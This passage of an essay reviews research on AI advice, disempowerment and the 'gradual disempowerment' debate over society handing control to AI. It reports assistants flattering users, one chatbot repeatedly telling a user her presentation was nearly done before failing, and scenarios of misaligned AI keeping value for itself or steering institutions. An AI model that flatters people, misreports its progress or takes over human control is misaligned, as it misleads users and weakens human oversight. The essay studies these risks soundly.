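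In conversations that users rated, disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June. A shift towards riskier topics can't fully explain this, because the rates also rose within those topics. But people who press feedback buttons aren't typical users. And if Claude was making fewer basic mistakes, users would have complained about them less, so troubling conversations would have made up a larger share of the feedback.

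The researchers saw each conversation in isolation, which is the most serious limitation for a comparison with the earring. The wearer hands over her life across years. A person doing the same with Claude might have hundreds of chats, each of them mild, and might never go back to tell Claude if they came to regret it. The low rates show that complete surrender within a single conversation is rare, but they can't show how many people are drifting towards it.

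### Whether the advice is any better

Unlike the earring's advice, a chatbot's advice isn't guaranteed to be good. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial of how such advice affects people, run for the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The 2,302 participants were broadly representative of the UK population. Most spent twenty minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model then over a year old. A control group chatted with it about hobbies.

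Two to three weeks later, 75.6 percent of the people who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 59.5 percent of the control group, who had received advice about their hobbies. People were about as likely to follow high-stakes advice as trivial advice. Giving the model personal information about the participant, like the earring's knowledge of its wearer, raised the share who followed its advice slightly, from 73.6 to 77.7 percent.

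The advice did little for their well-being. Right after the chat, people who had discussed a personal issue felt slightly worse than those who had discussed hobbies, but the difference was gone by the follow-up. Participants who followed the advice reported more improvement in well-being than those who ignored it, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. This pattern may only mean that people who are ready to change something both take advice and feel better.

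The trial tested only one chat and relied on participants' reports of their own behaviour. It also had no group who worked through the same problems alone, so it can't show whether the advice was better than what people would have decided for themselves. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) describes an experiment that did include a group without AI. The team gave 3,793 adults in the UK and US four scenarios that tempt people into well-known errors, such as sticking with a bad plan because of what they have already spent on it. AI advice could reduce these errors, but its effect depended on the error and on how the assistant presented the advice.

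The evidence from medicine is less encouraging. Researchers at the University of Oxford asked members of the public to identify a health condition and decide what to do about it. Those who used chatbots did no better than those who used traditional methods, even though the models excel at standard tests of medical knowledge. Newer models may well do better, but a chatbot with extensive medical knowledge can still fail to help the person asking. The earring never has this problem because it already understands its wearer.

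### Whether unused abilities weaken

Dentosal's question about training wheels and muscles is partly testable. After people stop using an assistant, they should do better if it worked like training wheels and worse if it did their exercise for them. Researchers have mostly studied students, with mixed results.

Liu, Sweet and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at a large US public university, reported in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor*. Among sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, roughly enough to move a student from the middle of the class to the 36th percentile. Across all courses, the estimated drop was 0.29 standard deviations, but the statistical evidence for it was weaker. Access to the tutor also lowered students' participation in the online course system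 by 0.90 standard deviations, so the tutor may have drawn them away from activities that would have taught them more.

Ghahramani's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (2026) describes an eight-week trial that had the opposite result. Teachers of 1,763 junior secondary pupils in Sierra Leone used Google's Gemini in about half of their maths lessons. Scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations, enough to lift an average pupil to about the 60th percentile, although pupils who were already strong gained most. According to the technical report, Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), the trial covered 48 classrooms, and a result this large would turn up by chance about three times in a hundred if the tutor made no difference. Google was testing its own product, but it had registered the trial in advance.

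Unlike the earring, the Sierra Leone tutor asked guiding questions in 76 percent of its messages and gave direct solutions in only 2 percent. Teachers also planned the lessons around it. This design may explain why the tutor helped, but the two trials also differed in country, age group and subjects, so they can't show whether it does. University students can benefit from AI. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a class-level gain of 0.26 standard deviations where instructors built AI tools for problems they had noticed in their own classes.

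*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), a smaller study of students learning to write proofs, separates assisted work from unassisted work. Students with early access to an AI support system scored about 2.6 points higher on homework than those who had to wait. They scored slightly lower on a midterm exam without AI, by a margin that could easily be chance, so their better homework did not come with a measurable gain in learning. Zhang (2026), in *Using AI could reduce exam scores by a fifth*, describes a much bigger gap among 26,000 Chinese students, but it comes from comparing students who used AI with students who didn't, and the two groups may have differed to begin with.

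None of this is quite atrophy, because a student who never learns to write a proof hasn't lost an ability she already had, as the wearer does. We can also infer little from eight weeks of maths lessons about how decades of delegation would affect someone's ability to choose a career or a spouse. The tutor trials do suggest that real products can pass the blogger's first test, at least when their designers make them hold back the answer.

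### People who feel more capable

Many people who use AI every day say it has given them more agency. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 2025 study of 51 daily chatbot users in New York, Berlin and Singapore. The Google-funded study included interviews of about two hours in people's homes and offices. Participants most often reported a greater ability to shape their own lives. Lotte, a flight attendant, had started making music. Koh, whose son is autistic, had learned enough to judge whether the clinicians were competent.

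People with unstable lives gained the most. Angela had several jobs, had recently lost a parent and felt estranged from her friends. She called her chatbot her personal trainer, nutritionist and big sister, and credited it with reversing her prediabetes and helping her leave her partner. Isaac, who had grown up feeling in control of his life, noticed no gain. For someone like Angela, the alternative may have been to face her problems with hardly any help, and an assistant that took over some decisions could still have left her with more real choices than before. Critics of the earring tend to imagine a wearer who, unlike Angela, was managing well before she put it on.

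The interviews record how participants feel, though, and someone wearing the earring would probably describe her life in similar terms. Beacock and colleagues accept that some of the gains may be illusory or may leave people less able later. Several participants worried about this too. Travis told himself "You're getting dumb" when he caught himself about to ask a chatbot for a simple sum.

The same event can also count as gained agency in this study and as a danger to agency in *Who's in Charge?*. One participant, Sarah, linked her AI use to leaving an unfaithful boyfriend. *Who's in Charge?* treats it as a warning sign when an assistant passes judgement on a user's partner and tells the user to leave. Whether such a breakup is a gain depends on whether the assistant was right about the partner and whether the user was acting on her own values, which interviews and transcripts can't easily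 establish.

### Where assistants differ from the earring

The Contra essay's author defends the earring but doesn't extend the defence to Claude. He takes Claude's advice seriously but follows his own judgement, because he thinks current models aren't superhuman enough, or clearly enough on his side, to deserve more trust. He also accepts uugr's point that Claude has a personality of its own, so anyone who let it act in their place would seem like a different person.

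Assistants make mistakes, but that doesn't always lead users to check the work and keep their own judgement in practice. Rhonda, another of the daily users, asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It told her several times that the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She made the presentation herself and kept using the chatbot, because she felt it had done so much for her overall.

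AI assistants also flatter their users, and nothing in the story suggests that the earring does. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, cites research by Cheng and colleagues in which advice from several models was more sycophantic than advice from people. Sharma and colleagues found that uncritical agreement was the most common way Claude put users' beliefs at risk. In the UK trial, people were more likely to follow advice from more flattering conversations.

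Part of the reason is who the assistant works for. The earring has no goal except the wearer's happiness, while the company that trains an assistant wants people to keep using it. Companies train partly on what users prefer, and users give high ratings to conversations that may disempower them. Sharma and colleagues used 360 invented prompts to test one of the models that score Claude's answers during training. Choosing the answers it scored highest made disempowering replies neither much more nor much less common, so the scoring did little to encourage or discourage Claude from taking over people's decisions.

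Finally, the earring first tells every wearer that they would be better off without it, and no assistant reliably tells new users the same. It isn't clear that such a warning would change much. In the UK trial, the researchers told participants to treat the chatbot's advice with caution, but three quarters of those who discussed a personal issue said they followed it. They may have thought the advice over and found it sensible, but the caution seems to have deterred few of them.

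## A society that hands its decisions to AI

Someone who decides that an AI assistant is bad for her can stop using it, but she can't make her employer, bank or government stop using AI, and their decisions shape her life too. Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that humanity could lose control of its economy, culture and states step by step as AI replaces people in them, rather than in a sudden takeover. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this could happen just because companies, officials and consumers keep choosing whatever works better, even if no AI system plots against anyone.

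Delegation alone wouldn't permanently disempower people. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the objectives, the rules and who is in charge. They would be permanently disempowered only if they lost both their influence and every realistic means of getting it back. Even then, they might be numerous and rich and hold all the official titles.

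### Why institutions have served people

People steer institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott. Kulveit and colleagues think people have more influence because institutions need them, and that this influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. Economies, cultures and states can't function without human work and thought, so they have had to keep people alive and reasonably cooperative.

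In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy, and about 60 percent of national income pays for labour. A woman can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money, and she can pay for it because somebody wants her work. None of them has to care about her. Rulers and ideas depend on people too. Even a dictator needs police officers who will obey. An ideology can badly harm its followers, but one that ruined them completely has tended to disappear with them.

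Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people to do the rest, but AI may be able to do the rest as well. An economy could then grow, and an ideology could spread, without benefiting people. People might live comfortably while their share of influence shrinks or, in a harsher version of the scenario, AI-run businesses might outbid them for land and energy until they struggle to afford necessities.

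### A state that no longer needs its taxpayers

Taxes show how the loss could spread from one institution to another. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to educate them and keep them willing to pay. Kulveit and colleagues, following the historian Charles Tilly, think this dependence helped make states more responsive. They contrast these governments with rentier states, which get most of their revenue from a source such as oil. Citizens who pay little tax take less part in politics, and the rulers can use the oil money to buy the loyalty of the elite and the army.

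If AI did most of the work, most tax revenue would come from AI profits, and any country could start to resemble a rentier state. People could still vote, but a government that ignored them or cut back their rights would have less to lose. A general strike wouldn't cut off most of its revenue, and AI surveillance might let the police break up protests before they grew.

Taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income would deal with poverty, but people who had already lost their economic power would then depend on the government for money. The government would no longer depend on their taxes, so it would have less reason to listen to them.

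Companies could make this worse by spending their growing profits on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Friendlier laws would then increase their profits further. Giving the state more control over AI-made media might protect people from manipulation, but it would also let the state decide what they hear.

Oil doesn't always have this effect. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so good institutions can outlast some of the pressures that produced them. But Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals and army.

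### Whether everyone would lose

Tom Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that most people could lose power this way but doubts that everyone would. If AI does all the work and earns no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. They can have AI invest it for them, and because they will be the customers with money, they will still influence which culture succeeds. He therefore expects power to concentrate among a few owners, executives and officials.

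He thinks those few would probably keep their power unless AI were misaligned, meaning that it pursued something other than what people want from it. With aligned AI, they would have truthful advisers to warn them, and they would be few enough to reach a deal. He guesses that a world where alignment is solved and everyone still loses power is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

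Kulveit replied in the comments that Davidson should be clear about whom a government's AI is aligned to. If it serves the state as an institution, the people at the top may end up rubber-stamping its decisions. If it serves the president personally, the country is heading toward dictatorship. He also doubted that people with formal power keep real power. English kings, for example, once had a large say in customs duties and could spend the proceeds. The modern tax office is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king no longer has much to do with it.

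Another commenter objected that the kings hardly lost their power quietly or gradually. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later British kings gave up power peacefully after seeing what had happened to those two. The objection is fair, and it makes the monarchy a better analogy for a violent AI takeover than for a gradual one.

Kulveit is more persuasive about culture. Davidson treats rich consumers as a safeguard, but culture helps shape what consumers want. Kulveit thinks anonymous social media accounts influence Elon Musk, for example, even though the people running them have almost no money.

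Davidson also tried to make the best case for the other side. He imagined about twenty leading AI companies in several rival blocs. People who let their AI spend some resources on its own pointless projects get ahead of those who don't, and then adopt beliefs that excuse it. Customers prefer AI that flatters them to AI that warns them, so companies stop selling the truthful kind. Eventually anyone who wants to compete must use AI systems that keep over 99 percent of the value for themselves. He found this more convincing than he had expected, though still unlikely. The flattery seems the least far-fetched part, since Claude's users tended to approve of conversations that could disempower them.

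His objection works well against the claim that all of humanity would lose control. But it offers little comfort to someone who owns no shares and whose work nobody needs, since she would be powerless whether an AI or a few dozen executives had taken over. Davidson also replies that handing decisions to AI could be good. People are often selfish and incompetent, and he thinks refusing to let an aligned AI govern could be a grave mistake if it would do better. This is close to celandine13's view that what matters for the wearer is having a good life, regardless of who runs it.

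### Whether people would let it happen

Davidson expects that a slow change would give people time to notice and respond. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks they would respond forcefully. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that speeds up disempowerment but not feedback that would slow it, as if people would do nothing. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on AI. Many of the workers now under threat are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. He also expects the United States, China and the European Union to take different paths, which makes a single worldwide slide less likely.

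This is a gap in the scenario, but his examples don't fill it. He concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. The writers had bargaining power because the studios needed their scripts, a need that AI could remove. Resistance therefore has its best chance early, while people still have work to withhold, but that is also when the harm is hardest to see.

Some of the paper's authors have been watching for early signs. *gradual disempowerment monthly roundup* reports that Albania appointed an AI system called Diella as a government minister, after using it as a chatbot for online public services. The title alone doesn't show how much Diella decides. Kulveit and colleagues worry more about human ministers keeping their titles while AI systems draft and interpret the laws.

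### How the earring compares

Kulveit and colleagues cite a 2016 post by Scott Alexander about automated corporations, not his earring story. jefftk (2026), in *Piercing My Ear for the Whispering Earring*, applies the story to current AI, mainly as it affects one user. He doesn't expect AI ever to be always right, as the earring is, but thinks it only has to become good enough that a person can't improve on its advice. For now, he and his AI catch each other's mistakes, though his help matters less with each new model. The same threshold would apply to a company, which could replace its managers with imperfect AI as long as it made fewer mistakes than they did.

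In both the story and the scenario, control passes in small steps that seem reasonable at the time, and nobody does anything hostile. *gradual disempowerment at the scale of one user* describes how its author asked a phone where to eat, went there and enjoyed the food. Later that week, the author tried to list the decisions they had made and couldn't cleanly separate them from the ones they had only approved. The author isn't sure this is any worse than ordinary, useful delegation. A minister who signs an AI-drafted law might have the same difficulty, with more at stake for everyone else.

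But the earring serves its wearer to the end, whereas the institutions in the scenario gradually stop serving people. A defender of the earring can point to the wearer's wealth and loving family, but in the scenario some people might be unable to afford food even as the AI economy booms. The milder version, in which people are comfortable but have no say, is much closer to Alexander's story, and people could disagree about it for the same reasons.

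The wearer also decides alone. There is only one earring, so nobody who refuses it has to compete with people who wear one. The story's usual moral, that people shouldn't hand their lives over to an optimizer, is hard advice for a company to follow if its rivals are delegating. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two firms each earn 10 while people run them:

| | Rival keeps people in charge | Rival delegates to AI |
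|---|---|---|
| **Firm keeps people in charge** | 10 | 4 |
| **Firm delegates to AI** | 14 | 10 |

Each firm does better by delegating, whatever the other does. Once both have delegated, they earn what they earned at the start, but people no longer run either of them. An earring advising one of these firms couldn't honestly begin by telling it to take the earring off, because that would be good advice only for both firms together.

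States face similar pressure from military rivals, and workers face it from colleagues. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) notes that people often describe using AI as a choice, even though employers and markets increasingly push them into it. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete with human-AI teams before they compete with AI working alone.

Finally, Kadmi could question every wearer and get the only earring locked away, but no investigator has that kind of authority over every company and state. Kadmi had also used his own judgement for all but two hours of his life, whereas Kulveit and colleagues expect that officials reviewing an AI's decisions may need other AI systems to understand those decisions.

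### Help that leaves people something to decide

If refusing AI does so much harm, the kind of help AI gives matters. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (Koralus, 2025) describes a dilemma. People who refuse AI may become ineffective, especially against competitors who use it, and may lose faith in their ability to act at all. People who accept it may set fewer of their own priorities over time, which Koralus calls "autocomplete for life." He calls the first danger a loss of agency and the second a loss of autonomy, though agency in the broader sense covers both.

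One option is to tell AI to improve people's well-being and let it work out how much choice they need, which is more or less what the earring does. Koralus compares this to nudging, in which a government or employer influences a choice without removing any options. An employer might enrol everyone in a pension plan and let them opt out. The plan may well be good for them, but some people will stay in it only because they never read the form. Koralus fears that AI could steer people like this in almost everything, which would amount to a soft totalitarianism.

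The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who helped develop the idea of nudging, argues that nudging is inevitable because every choice comes in some form. Koralus replies that many old cities grew up without a planner, and that little is gained by calling the result urban planning. Likewise, a choice can have a form that nobody designed to influence it.

He wants AI to behave more like Socrates, asking questions that help people examine and revise their own judgements. The maths tutor in Sierra Leone did something similar for schoolchildren. But questions can also steer people, since whoever asks them decides what to bring up. This approach also wouldn't do much about competition, because a trader whose AI asks thoughtful questions will probably lose money to one whose AI simply trades.

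In *Free to Optimize*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009) considers a much more powerful helper, a superintelligence that wants people's lives to go well. He warns that its help might be so thorough that people's choices no longer affect what happens to them, or that people might trust it so much that they stop trying.

He imagines an AI that wants a woman to make at least $1,000,000. It predicts that she will earn $999,750 by herself, so it gives her $250. On one view, she has earned 99.975 percent of the money. On another, her work made no difference to the total, because the AI would have made up any shortfall it predicted. If it had predicted that she would earn nothing, it would have given her the whole $1,000,000.

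If the AI instead gives her a million dollars regardless of what she earns, she ends up with 1,000,000 + *e*, or $1,999,750, and every dollar she earns adds to her total. The second AI gives her four thousand times as much money as the first, yet leaves more of her future up to her. By this standard, the trouble with the earring is that nothing that happens to the wearer late in her life depends on her own decisions, rather than how much it helps her.

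Yudkowsky tentatively proposes that the superintelligence improve the rules of the world and then leave people alone. The rules should be stable and simple enough for people to learn and use. For example, people know that gravity makes no exceptions, so they design an aeroplane's wings accordingly instead of praying for it to stay up. He adds that modern law fails this test because no one can know all the regulations. Laws written by AI could fail it more badly.

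One reader worried that the rules people want might be so complicated that only a mind could apply them. A rule that nobody may starve is easy to state, but something has to keep finding out who is hungry. Yudkowsky's solution also assumes a helper strong enough to set the rules for everybody, which would end the race between firms and states.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest rules that existing governments could pass, such as requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxing AI revenue to pay for human participation. They expect these to be mostly stopgaps. The more money such a rule costs companies, the more they gain by getting round it, and a country that adopts it alone may fall behind those that don't.
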